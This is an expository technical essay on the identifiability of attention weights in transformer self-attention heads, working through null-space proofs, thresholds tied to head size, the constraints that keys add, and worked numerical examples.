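# Identifiability of Attention Weights in Self-Attention Models

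## What attention weights are and what it means to identify them

Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, use self-attention to combine information from different places in a text. For each token (a word or a piece of one), each of the network's many attention heads averages information from the tokens of the text. The attention weights set how much each token counts in that average. They are never negative and sum to one, so they look like percentages, and people often read them as a record of what information the model used.

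Attention weights are identifiable if only one set of them is consistent with the model's computation. Whether this holds depends on what we observe, such as the output of a single head or only the model's final prediction, and on which alternative weights we allow.

### One attention head, step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, and the examples here use the sizes of its base model. Each token enters a layer as a vector of d = 512 numbers. In the first layer, this vector encodes the token and its position; in later layers, it is the previous layer's output. A text of n tokens is represented as a table with n rows and 512 columns.

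A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. Queries and keys must have the same size, d_k, because the next step takes their dot product. Values have size d_v, and both sizes are 64 in the base model.

To get the weights for one token, the head first takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key (multiplying matching entries and adding the results) and divides each dot product by √d_k. The results are called scores. The division is meant to help training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would make the gradient through the next step extremely small.

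That next step is the softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. For example, if three tokens have scores 0, 1.10 and 0, the exponentials are about 1, 3 and 1, which add up to 5, so the weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Every weight is above zero, however low its score, unless the token is masked. Models that generate text mask later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the weights, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Scores of 5, 6.10 and 5 therefore give the same three weights.

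The head then averages the value vectors with these weights. Each of the n tokens has its own row of weights, and these rows form the matrix A. The output projection, a fourth learned matrix, then turns each averaged vector of 64 numbers back into one of 512. Projecting the values before averaging them gives the same result, so the head's output is the product AT, where T is the matrix whose rows are the projected value vectors.

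Written this way, the head splits into two parts. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that A determines which tokens the information comes from, while the value matrix and the projection determine what information moves. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) instead divides the computation into two successive phases. The first computes the weights from queries and keys, and the second uses them to average the values.

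Each layer runs several heads in parallel, eight in the base model. In the original description, the layer concatenates the heads' averaged vectors and multiplies the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and showed that the layer's attention output equals the sum of the heads' separately projected vectors. The model adds this sum to the incoming token vectors, and a feed-forward network then processes each token on its own.

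An attention head computes its attention weights afresh for each text, producing 100 weights for a text of ten tokens and 10,000 for a text of a hundred. These weights are distinct from the model's parameters, which are the entries of the learned matrices and stay fixed once training ends. The base model has 131,072 parameters per head.

### Two sets of weights, one output

Suppose, for simplicity, that three tokens have the scalar values 0, 1 and 2, and that the head has no output projection. With weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the head's output is 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1. With weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), it is 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1. The first set puts most of the weight on the middle token and the second puts most of it on the outer two, but the output is the same, so everything computed from it is also the same.

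Two ideas from linear algebra explain when this happens. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none of them can be built by scaling and adding the others. The matrix with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) has rank 2, since the third row is the sum of the first two. The matrix with rows (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1.

The left null space of T is the set of changes to a row of weights that leave the head's output unchanged. It consists of every row vector u with uT = 0, and its dimension is n minus the rank of T. For the rank 2 matrix above, it consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −1), because the first two rows sum to the third.

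Weights must sum to one, though, so the entries of any allowed change must sum to zero. The entries of (1, 1, −1) sum to 1, so that change is not allowed, and the weights are unique for those three value vectors.

The values 0, 1 and 2 form a matrix of rank 1, so the left null space has dimension 2. Requiring the entries to sum to zero leaves only the multiples of (1, −2, 1). Every set of weights with output 1 therefore has the form (0.2 + s, 0.6 − 2s, 0.2 + s), with s between −0.2 and 0.3. The middle token has all the weight when s = −0.2, and the outer tokens have half each when s = 0.3. Softmax never gives exact zeros, so it can approach these two endpoints but not reach them.

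The rows (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 4) allow the same range of weights, even though each value now has two entries, because the second entry is always double the first. Rank matters here, not the number of columns. In a real head of the base model, T has 512 columns, but its rank is at most 64 because 64 numbers determine each row. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses this kind of counting to prove a theorem about texts with more tokens than a value vector has entries.

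### Where the word "identifiable" comes from

Bellman and Åström (1970) introduced the term "identifiability" in mathematical biology in *On Structural Identifiability*. They wanted to know how much of a system's internal structure can be learned from measuring its inputs and outputs, and which experiments would uniquely determine its internal couplings.

*Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) gives the modern definition. A model is structurally identifiable if different parameter values always give different outputs, given unlimited, noise-free data. One of the paper's counterexamples is θ₁ · exp(θ₂x + θ₃). Halving θ₁ and adding log 2 to θ₃ leaves the output unchanged for every x, so no amount of data can distinguish the two settings.

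Practical identifiability concerns whether finite, noisy data determine the parameters with acceptable precision. The acceptable level of precision is a matter of judgement, and *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) notes that practical identifiability still has no universally accepted mathematical definition. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021) argue in *On structural and practical identifiability* that it is harder than structural identifiability when one models experimental data.

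Changing the token values in the three-token example to (0, 0), (1, 0.001) and (2, 0) makes the weights structurally identifiable, but a measurement error of 0.001 is enough to hide the difference between some sets of weights. For example, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give the output (1, 0.0006), and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give (1, 0.0002).

Parameters of attention networks can also be hard to recover when there is noise, even if the exact output determines them uniquely. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, tried to recover one unknown parameter of this kind. As the standard deviation of the noise rose from 1.57 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.57 × 10⁻⁷, the relative error rose from half a percent to 131 percent.

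These ideas apply to attention weights only by analogy, as Brunner and colleagues say, because the weights are not parameters. If we fix one text and treat the value vectors as known, the head's output is a linear function of the weights, which act like the unknown coefficients in a regression.

The analogy with regression is limited because a researcher can collect more data for a regression but can't collect more observations of the attention weights on a given text. A new text has new weights. All the evidence about one row of weights is in one output vector. Other texts can help only through the learned matrices, which are the same for all texts.

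### Several questions under one name

Brunner and colleagues ask whether one head's attention weights on one text can be determined from the head's output when the values are known. This is the narrowest version of the identifiability question. Any non-negative rows that sum to one count as alternative weights. With the values 0, 1 and 2, the weights can't always be determined, because an output of 1 results both from putting all the weight on 1 and from splitting it equally between 0 and 2.

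Bhardwaj and colleagues keep the same observation but count another set of weights as an alternative only if some queries and keys of the head's size could produce it. This can rule out alternatives because all n rows of weights share the same n keys, so rows that are each possible alone may be impossible together.

It does not always restore uniqueness. Suppose queries and keys are single numbers, and the three tokens have keys 0, 1.10 and 0. A token with query 1 then has the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Multiplying the head's query matrix by −0.63 changes the scores to 0, −0.69 and 0, and the weights to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). With these keys, every query gives the outer two tokens equal weights, so the output is 1 for each token of the text whatever the query matrix is.

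The question can also be about the function on all inputs, as in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024). Two heads are then equivalent only if they agree on every text, and the altered head is not equivalent to the original. If the third token is replaced with one that has the same key but the value 5, the original head's output for the token with query 1 is 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6, and the altered head's is 0.2 + 2.0 = 2.2. This second text separates two heads that the first text could not, and Henry and colleagues proved that this works in general for a single softmax head.

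In their theorem, the function determines the product of the key and query matrices, but not the two matrices individually. They call this product the attention matrix, which is different from A, the matrix of weights. As Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) describe in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, applying any invertible matrix to the queries and undoing it in the keys leaves every score the same. The simplest case is doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix. So the whole function can determine the attention weights on every text without determining the parameters that produce them.

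In other work, the observed data contain less than a head's output. If we observe only a layer's output, a change in one head can cancel a change in another. For example, when two heads both have the values 0, 1 and 2, raising one head's output by 0.1 and lowering the other's by 0.1 does not change their sum.

Even more sets of weights are possible if one sees only the final prediction. For example, if a classifier labels a text positive whenever the three-token head's output exceeds 0.5, the weights (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) change the output from 1 to 1.7 but leave the label the same. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, also compared predictions, searching for weights as far as possible from the original ones that moved a trained model's prediction by no more than a small tolerance. Their test requires approximate agreement, whereas the proofs about single heads require exact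 equality.

If two sets of attention weights give the same head output and the rest of the model is unchanged, they also give the same layer output and the same prediction, but a match at a later level does not guarantee a match at an earlier one.

Reviews of the field are sometimes imprecise about this. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes from the prediction experiments that "multiple attention patterns can implement the same computation", but identical predictions cannot show that, because the vectors inside the model may differ a great deal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes from the same line of work that the model's output does not uniquely identify attention, which is correct as long as "output" means the prediction.

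### What uniqueness would and would not give an interpreter

Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" and printed attention patterns in their appendix. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), people still widely use attention weights to debug and analyse models.

In the three-token example, someone who saw the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) would conclude that the head relied mainly on the middle token, while someone who saw (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) would conclude that it relied on that token least. The output gives no reason to prefer either conclusion.

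Anyone running the model can print the weights the head computed, but when those weights are not identifiable, other weights would have produced the same output. Brunner and colleagues say that explanations based on non-identifiable attention "may be unwarranted". The "may" seems right, because the computed weights alone can support a claim about how the head scored the tokens, though not a claim about what the output depended on.

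Uniqueness would not be enough for that second kind of claim either. For example, the weights are unique when the values are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If those weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the first token has 90 percent of the weight but adds a zero vector to the output. It affects the output only by leaving less weight for the other two tokens.

After the first layer, a token's vector mixes information from several words, so a large weight on a position is not the same as a large weight on the word originally there. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to measure this mixing in BERT, a language encoder from Google. They found that after one layer, the original word's median contribution to its own vector was less than 35 percent for most token types.

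## Proofs for a single input: when many weights give the same output

Brunner and colleagues proved that once a text is long enough, a head's output no longer determines its attention weights, even if every value vector is known exactly. The proof is mostly a count of equations and unknowns. For each token, the output gives at most d_v independent equations, while the row of weights has n unknowns, one for each token in the text, so a long text has more unknowns than equations.

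### The null-space theorem

The matrix T is the product of the token vectors (n × d), the value matrix (d × d_v) and the output projection (d_v × d). The rank of a product never exceeds the rank of any factor, and the rank of a matrix never exceeds its number of rows or columns, so rank(T) ≤ min(n, d_v).

The left null space of T therefore has at least n − d_v dimensions when the number of tokens n exceeds d_v. Adding some of the vectors in this space to the attention weights would break the rule that the weights sum to one.

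To exclude changes that stop the weights from summing to one, Brunner and colleagues attach a column of ones to T. Multiplying a change u by this column gives the sum of u's entries, so u[T, 1] = 0 holds exactly when u does not change the output and its entries sum to zero. The extra column raises the rank by at most one, so the allowed changes form a space of dimension at least n − d_v − 1.

The new weights must also be non-negative. Softmax makes every original weight positive, so a small enough step in any direction keeps them all non-negative. The largest possible step is the one at which some weight first reaches zero. Its size is the smallest ratio of a token's weight to its decrease per unit step, among the tokens whose weights decrease.

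For example, take four tokens whose values are the corners of a square, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with no output projection. The weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) give the output (0.4, 0.3). The changes that keep both the output and the sum of the weights fixed are the multiples of (1, −1, −1, 1). Since weights can't be negative, the largest multiple we can add is 0.2, which brings the third weight to zero and gives (0.6, 0.1, 0, 0.3). The largest we can subtract is 0.1, which brings the last weight to zero and gives (0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0). All three sets of weights give the same output, but the last token's weight is 0.1 in the first, 0.3 in the second and 0 in the third.

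At each end of the range, one token has lost all its weight. One can drop it and repeat the step with the others as long as more than d_v + 1 tokens remain. Any output of a head with values of size 64 is therefore a weighted average of at most 65 value vectors, whatever the length of the text. This is a case of Carathéodory's theorem on convex sets. Softmax can approximate such an average as closely as one likes. So if such a head spreads its weight over 500 tokens, its output alone is not evidence that it needed more than 65 of them.

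### The exact threshold

The theorem guarantees that other weights give the same output when n > d_v + 1. The paper's abstract sets the limit one token lower, at texts longer than the head dimension, but that limit applies to weights that need not sum to one. Bhardwaj and colleagues similarly conclude that a head with values of size 64 has identifiable weights for up to 64 tokens. This is correct, but the limit can be raised to 65.

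The weights can still be unique with 65 tokens because they sum to one. Given this constraint, they are unique if the n − 1 differences between the first token's value vector and the others are linearly independent. A space of d_v dimensions can contain up to d_v independent vectors, so the weights are unique for up to d_v + 1 tokens unless the differences happen to be linearly dependent. In two dimensions, three points form a triangle, and every point inside it is an average of the corners in only one way. With a fourth point, as in the square, a point inside can be an average of the corners in more than one way.

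*Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) gives an algorithm that works exactly at this limit for a model with one layer, one head and a d × d value matrix of rank d. The algorithm first feeds in single tokens. A lone token has weight 1, so the output equals its value. The algorithm then feeds in a text of d + 1 tokens, which are the zero vector and the d unit vectors. If Z holds their values and Y the outputs, the attention weights are [Y, 1][Z, 1]⁻¹. The inverse exists because [Z, 1] is square and its rows are independent. For d = 2 and the values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the output (0.3, 0.5) can come only from the weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

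Two tokens in a real text sometimes have the same value vector. The output then depends only on the sum of their weights, however short the text. The original transformer avoids this for repeated words by adding a position vector to each token. Many newer models instead encode position by rotating the queries and keys, which leaves the values unchanged. In the first layer of such a model, both copies of "the" in "the cat sat on the mat" have the same value vector. The head may well give them different weights, because their keys differ, but its output determines only the sum. In later layers, the copies carry information from different contexts, so their values usually differ, though perhaps only slightly.

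### When one token has nearly all the weight

The step that keeps weights non-negative works only if the weights being reduced are positive. If one token has all the weight, only that token's weight can fall, so an alternative exists only if some allowed change has a single negative entry, at that token. This means the token's value vector must be a weighted average of other tokens' value vectors. With the values 0, 1 and 2, putting all the weight on the middle token gives the same output as putting half on each outer token. With the square, no corner is a weighted average of the other three, so there is no alternative to putting all the weight on one corner.

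Brunner and colleagues mention this exception as an extreme case, since softmax never gives one token all the weight. Heads can come close, though, and then the alternatives may be nearly identical. If the weights on the square are (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), no entry can change by more than 0.01. There are still infinitely many alternatives, but a reader would draw the same conclusion from any of them. The dimension of the null space alone is therefore a poor guide to how misleading a particular row of weights could be.

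### How much a real text leaves open

A row of n attention weights has n − 1 free numbers because the weights sum to 1. The head's output generically fixes d_v of them. With d_v = 64 and a text of 128 tokens, 63 of the 127 free numbers remain undetermined. With 512 tokens, the maximum for the original BERT, 447 of the 511 remain undetermined.

Recent models have somewhat larger heads and accept far longer texts. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's report on an open-weight model released in October 2026, gives a head size of 128 and a context length of at least 128K tokens, which we take as 131,072. In most of the model's layers, each token can attend only to a local window of 2,048 tokens, while the remaining layers are global and cover the whole text.

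| Value size | Tokens a row covers | Free numbers in the row | Left undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 65 | 64 | 0 |
| 64 | 128 | 127 | 63 (50%) |
| 64 | 512 | 511 | 447 (87%) |
| 128 | 2,048 | 2,047 | 1,919 (94%) |
| 128 | 131,072 | 131,071 | 130,943 (99.9%) |

Doubling the head size from 64 to 128 raised the threshold from 65 tokens to 129, but context length grew by a factor of 256 between BERT and Muse Glimmer. The theorem therefore applies to much more of what a current model does than of what models did when Brunner and colleagues published it.

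### Causal masking keeps the early rows unique

The last two lines of the table describe tokens late in a text. In a model that generates text, masking leaves only i unknown weights in token i's row, rather than n, so the allowed changes have dimension i − d_v − 1. Row i is generically unique when i ≤ d_v + 1, however much text follows.

The mask helps by ruling out alternative weights. Suppose the first three tokens have the values 0, 2 and 1, and the second token averages the first two equally, for an output of 1. Without the mask, putting all the weight on the third token would also give 1. The mask prevents the second token from attending to the third, so equal weights on the first two are the only solution for the second row.

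For a head with values of size 64, the first 65 rows stay identifiable with the mask. They make up just over half of a 128-token text and about an eighth of a 512-token text. Across all rows, the longer text has 100,128 undetermined numbers with the mask and 228,864 without it. The mask's effect on identifiability is negligible in long contexts. In Muse Glimmer, only the rows for the first 129 tokens stay identifiable, about one in a thousand of the full context. The local layers don't extend this range, because their window is much larger than 129 tokens.

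### From one head to a whole layer

All of this assumes that we observe each head's output separately, but the rest of the model receives only their sum. A layer with h heads has h(n − 1) free weights for each token, and the sum has d entries. So uniqueness generically requires h(n − 1) ≤ d, in addition to the condition n − 1 ≤ d_v for each head.

In the standard design these are the same condition, because the head sizes add up to the width of the model. The base transformer has 8 heads of size 64 and a width of 512, so both conditions allow 65 tokens. In a real layer, each head's projection maps its output into its own 64-dimensional subspace of the 512 dimensions, and if these subspaces don't overlap, each head's contribution can be recovered from the sum. In the earlier example, where one head's output rose by 0.1 and the other's fell by 0.1, the changes cancelled because both heads added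 their outputs into a single number.

Muse Glimmer's 32 heads of size 128 produce 4,096 numbers in total, which is less than the model's width of 6,656, so the single-head limit of 129 tokens also applies to the layer. Groups of 16 heads share the same values, but this doesn't change the count because each head has its own output projection.

By contrast, in Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, the heads together produce 12,288 numbers, which the layer has to reduce to 7,168. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 96 attention heads and an attention width of 7,168, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* gives a value size of 128. The condition h(n − 1) ≤ d then allows at most 75 tokens, compared with 129 for a single head. This limit applies to only 24 of the model's 93 layers, because the other 69 use a form of linear attention that has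 no softmax weights. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes how the November successor, K3.1 Pro, replaced those 24 layers with sparse attention. Each token there attends to a selection of earlier tokens, and the size of that selection replaces n.

Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, makes the stronger claim that no later linear map can recover one head's contribution from the sum, including in standard models. For BERT-base, which has 12 heads of size 64, Cirrincione calculates that isolating one head requires 704 additional numbers per token, or 360,448 for a text of 512 tokens.

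This claim seems wrong for anyone who knows the model's parameters. BERT's head sizes add up to its width of 768, and Cirrincione accepts that the map from the 12 head outputs to their sum is then generically one-to-one. Someone with the output projection matrix can invert it and recover every head's vector with a linear map. The proof wrongly assumes that a head's projection maps two different vectors to the same output, which a projection of rank 64 cannot do with vectors of 64 numbers. The figure of 704 is how many numbers the other 11 heads contribute, not how many alternatives are compatible with a given sum.

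Cirrincione also changed the value and output matrices of every head numerically, in ways that cancel, and found that the layer's output stayed the same to a relative error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. These changes also preserve each head's contribution and attention weights, so the check does not test whether the heads are separable.

A weaker version of the claim is true. Without the projection matrix, each head's contribution can't be recovered from the sum. In a layer like those of Kimi K3, where the combined head outputs have more dimensions than the model's width, the contributions can't be separated even with the matrix. For each token, a 5,120-dimensional space of changes to the head outputs has no effect on the sum.

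### Ranks in trained models

The theorem gives only an upper limit on the rank of T. Above the threshold, this limit is enough to show that the weights are not unique, since a lower rank leaves even more weights that give the same output. Below the threshold, the weights are unique only if the rank is as high as the shape of T allows, so the rank has to be measured.

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a model with a single encoder layer to predict the sentiment of IMDB film reviews. They then computed the rank of T in its first head for reviews of different lengths. T had the highest possible rank in each case, which was the number of tokens for reviews of up to 64 tokens and 64 for longer ones.

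Bhardwaj and colleagues computed the rank of T by counting its nonzero singular values. Changing the weights by a step of length one along a direction with singular value σ moves the output by a distance σ. Because of rounding errors, computed singular values are rarely exactly zero, so a cutoff is needed to decide which ones count as zero. For token vectors of the usual 512 numbers and texts of at most 512 tokens, their cutoff was about 0.00006 times the largest singular value, so a direction almost 16,000 times weaker than the strongest one still counted toward the rank.

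One head of a one-layer classifier is a small sample. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) checked all 144 heads of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 small. Each head has size 64, and every query, key, value and output matrix had numerical rank 64. The product of a head's value and output matrices therefore also has rank 64, so the learned parameters don't prevent T from reaching its maximum. But T also depends on the input tokens, and the study does not include measurements of T.

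They did find a few singular values close to zero. To take their sizes into account, they computed an effective rank, which is 64 if all 64 singular values are equal and approaches 1 if a single one dominates. The average was fairly close to 64, but some heads were noticeably lower, especially in their output matrices.

### Why tiny singular values matter

A very small singular value makes the weights almost unidentifiable even when the exact rank is full. If one knows the output only to within an error ε, the weights are uncertain by about ε/σ along a direction with singular value σ.

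In the earlier example with the values (0, 0), (1, 0.001) and (2, 0), a step of length one that moves weight from the first token to the third changes the output by about 1.4. A step of the same length that moves weight from the middle token equally to the two outer ones changes it by only 0.0008. An output error of 0.001 allows a step of length 1.2 in that direction, which is enough to reduce the middle token's weight from 1 to 0.

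The rank of such a matrix depends on the cutoff. It is 2 with the cutoff of Bhardwaj and colleagues, but 1 with the relative tolerance of 0.001 that *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) uses for the value vectors of pretrained models. Both cutoffs are valid, but the looser tolerance is closer to the precision at which many models run. In bfloat16, a common number format for large models, 1.002 rounds to 1. Someone interpreting the model can tell two sets of weights apart by redoing the calculation with more digits, but if their outputs round to the same numbers, the later layers receive identical inputs.

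For this reason, some studies replace the exact rank with measures that change gradually. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) uses the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank is low for the queries, keys and values in every layer of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and usually a little higher for values than for queries and keys. *KV-CoRE* (2026) applies a normalized effective rank to keys and values from large datasets, and finds that this rank varies with both the layer and the data.

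These results suggest that many directions in the values are weak, but they don't directly imply a lower threshold. The values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a stable rank of 2. Adding 100 to the first entry of each lowers the stable rank almost to 1, yet the weights are exactly as easy to recover, because they sum to one and the shift just adds 100 to the first entry of every output. A low stable rank can therefore come from a large component that all tokens share. The relevant singular values for identifying weights are those computed after subtracting the average value vector. Ranks pooled over a dataset are also a poor guide to a single text, which may use fewer directions.

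The same problem affects the count for whole layers. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) used 10 million activation vectors from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the attention outputs had an effective rank of around 60 percent of the model's width, compared with about 90 percent for the feed-forward outputs and for the token vectors that pass between layers. The model has 32 heads of size 128 and a width of 4,096, so the condition h(n − 1) ≤ d allows up to 129 tokens. If only 60 percent of the width were usable, it would allow about 77. This is a rough estimate, since effective rank is not a hard limit and weak directions still carry some information.

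## What the key vectors add

Bhardwaj and colleagues object that the null-space theorem includes alternative attention weights that no queries and keys of the head's size could produce. They argue that such alternatives don't make the head's real weights ambiguous.

The size of the keys, d_k, limits the rank of the score matrix. For a text of n tokens, the scores form an n × n matrix, which is the product of an n × d_k matrix of queries and a d_k × n matrix of keys, so its rank is at most d_k. With keys of size 64 and a text of 128 tokens, at least half the rows of scores are linear combinations of the other rows.

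Suppose three tokens have values 0, 1 and 2, single-number keys 0, 1 and 2, and queries 0, log 2 and −log 2. The rows of attention weights are then (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/7, 2/7, 4/7) and (4/7, 2/7, 1/7), and the outputs are 1, 10/7 and 4/7. Replacing the second row with (1/21, 10/21, 10/21) would leave its output unchanged. But the new row requires the last two tokens to have equal keys, while the third row requires their keys to differ, so no single-number keys can produce both. Bhardwaj and colleagues would therefore reject this replacement, although Brunner and colleagues would count it as an alternative.

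### The proof for raw scores

Bhardwaj and colleagues begin with a simplified head that uses the scores as weights, without a softmax. An alternative weight matrix then only has to give the same output and have rank at most d_k. They prove that such alternatives exist whenever the text has more tokens than a value vector has entries.

The proof starts with d_k linearly independent rows of the score matrix and writes every other row as a linear combination of them. It then adds any vector from the left null space of T to each of the chosen rows and recomputes the other rows from the altered ones, using the same coefficients. The new matrix still has rank at most d_k. Every row has changed by a combination of null-space vectors, which is also in the null space, so the output is the same.

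This construction changes only the keys. The first entries of all the keys form a list of n numbers, the second entries form another, and so on. Adding a null-space vector to any of these lists does not change the output. For 128 tokens and vectors of size 64, there are 64 lists with 64 free directions each, or 4,096 in total.

### What changes with the softmax

With the softmax restored, the alternative rows must also be non-negative and sum to one, and the rank limit applies to the scores that produce them. Taking the logarithm of each weight recovers the scores up to an unknown constant per row, since adding a constant to a row of scores doesn't change the softmax output. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore ask which constants give the score matrix the lowest rank. For an arbitrary alternative, even the best choice may leave a rank of n − 1, which no head can produce if n exceeds d_k + 1.

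Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) proved in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* that a head can produce any positive weights if its keys have at least as many entries as the text has tokens and the token vectors are linearly independent. Their proof takes the logarithms of the desired weights as scores and then solves for the query and key matrices. For longer texts, the keys limit which weights a head can produce, which the researchers regard as a defect. When they trained BERT-large with 32 heads per layer instead of 8, at the same number of parameters, its F1 score on the question-answering test SQuAD fell from 90.89 to 90.45. Smaller value vectors may also have contributed to the drop, because splitting a layer into more heads shrinks the values along with the keys.

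The rank of the attention weights does not determine whether a head can produce them. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) proves that scores of rank 2 can become weights of full rank. *Intrinsic Interaction Geometry Controls the Low-Rank Complexity of Softmax Attention* (2026) gives a construction in which token j has the key (j, −j²) and a token that should attend to token m has the query s · (2m, 1). Up to a constant for the row, the score for token j is then −s(m − j)², which is highest at j = m. With s = log 20, each immediate neighbour of m gets a twentieth of m's weight, and m gets about 91 percent of the total. This works for every token and any length of text, but at 512 tokens the scores would reach the hundreds of thousands, which makes such a head unlikely in practice.

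So with keys of only two entries, every token can already put most of its weight on any other token, although small keys still restrict which combinations of exact weights the rows can have. *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices* (Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller, 2021) shows more generally that keys whose size grows with the logarithm of n can approximate any pattern in which each row and column has only a few nonzero weights of comparable size. The bound on key size is loose, however. For 512 tokens that each attend to a single token, with every other weight below a tenth of the main one, it requires keys of more than 4,000 entries. It also grows with the square of the number of nonzero weights per row, so it is of little use for heads that spread their attention widely.

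Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude from the softmax analysis that weights become more identifiable as the keys get smaller. They introduce this claim with "We postulate", but in their conclusion they say they "proved" how to use d_k in this way. The paper contains no such proof. Part of the claim is easy to establish. Any score matrix of rank at most 32 also has rank at most 64, so shrinking the keys from 64 dimensions to 32 can remove alternatives to a given set of weights but can never add any. It is harder to determine whether any alternatives remain.

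### A thousand random alternatives

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the idea on a classifier trained on IMDB film reviews. They sampled reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, just above the 65-token length at which the null-space theorem does not guarantee that alternative weights exist. For each review, they constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights with exactly the same head output. They changed each row of weights by adding a random combination of null-space directions, with coefficients drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, scaled down until no weight was negative.

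They then took logarithms and subtracted the first column from every column, which gives the lowest rank that any choice of row constants can achieve. Every resulting score matrix had a rank above 64, the most that the head's keys permit, so the head could not have produced any of the sampled alternatives.

This result was certain in advance, whether or not producible alternatives exist. *Singularity of Data Analytic Operations* (2013) states that the matrices of any one fixed rank below the maximum form a smooth set of lower dimension than the space of all matrices. Matrices of limited rank therefore form a thin surface in that space, and a random draw from the whole space lands on it with probability zero, just as a random point in a room has no chance of lying exactly on a given sheet of paper. The weights that the head actually computed also lie on this surface, so a random draw would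 miss them too.

The experiment shows that typical alternatives from the null-space theorem are not producible, which supports the objection to the original proof. Finding out whether any producible alternatives exist requires searching along the surface or working out how large it is.

### Counting the producible alternatives

To find the size of the surface, we can subtract each row's average from its scores. This doesn't affect the weights, and it leaves exactly one score matrix for each set of weights. Lee (2026) studies these centred scores in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* and notes that the head size still limits their rank. Each row now sums to zero, so the other columns determine the last one, which leaves an n × (n − 1) matrix of rank at most d_k.

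*Desingularization of bounded-rank matrix sets* (2016) states the standard formula for the dimension of the set of n × m matrices of rank r, which is (n + m)r − r². With m = n − 1 and r = d_k, the producible weights have dimension d_k(2n − 1 − d_k). For 128 tokens and keys of size 64, the dimension is 64 × 191 = 12,224.

Counting queries and keys directly gives the same number. Together they contain 2 × 128 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. Of these, 64² = 4,096 don't affect the attention weights, because any invertible matrix applied to the queries can be undone in the keys. Another 64 don't affect them because adding one vector to all the keys only adds a constant to each row of scores, so 12,224 remain. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) finds the same square term among a head's parameters and also concludes that smaller heads are better identified, but it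 is about identifying the parameters, not the attention weights.

Keeping the output the same imposes d_v conditions per token, or 128 × 64 = 8,192 in total. The producible weights have 12,224 dimensions, which leaves a surplus of 12,224 − 8,192 = 4,032. A smooth map from a space of 12,224 dimensions to one of 8,192 can't be one-to-one. Except for a negligible set of weights, every producible set belongs to a family of producible sets that has at least 4,032 dimensions and gives the same output. Without the key constraint, the weights have 128 × 127 = 16,256 dimensions and the surplus is 8,064. The keys therefore halve the surplus in this case, but generic weights are still not unique.

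The number 4,032 is 63 × 64, which suggests how to build the alternatives. An invertible matrix and a shift can bring the keys of 65 tokens to any standard position, so only the other 63 keys matter. If one of those keys moves slightly, adjusting each token's query can generically restore that token's old output in a standard head, because the query and the output each have 64 numbers.

In the three-token example, one key is free in this sense. Move the third key from 2 to 1, so that the keys are 0, 1 and 1, and change the queries to 0, log 10 and −log 3.25. The weights become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/21, 10/21, 10/21) and (13/21, 4/21, 4/21), and the outputs are still 1, 10/7 and 4/7. No head could produce this second row while the third row stayed the same, but a head can produce it once the third row changes too. The key constraint means that a single free number changes the three rows together,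 whereas without it each row would have its own free number and could change independently.

When keys and values have the same size, the surplus simplifies to d_k(n − 1 − d_k), which is positive when the text has more than d_k + 1 tokens. For a head of size 64, that is again more than 65 tokens. Bhardwaj and colleagues are right that the original proof uses alternatives no head could produce, but the threshold is still the same for a standard head without a mask.

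| Tokens | Surplus with any weights allowed | Surplus with keys of size 64 | Largest key size with no surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 66 | 64 | 57 |
| 128 | 8,064 | 4,032 | 37 |
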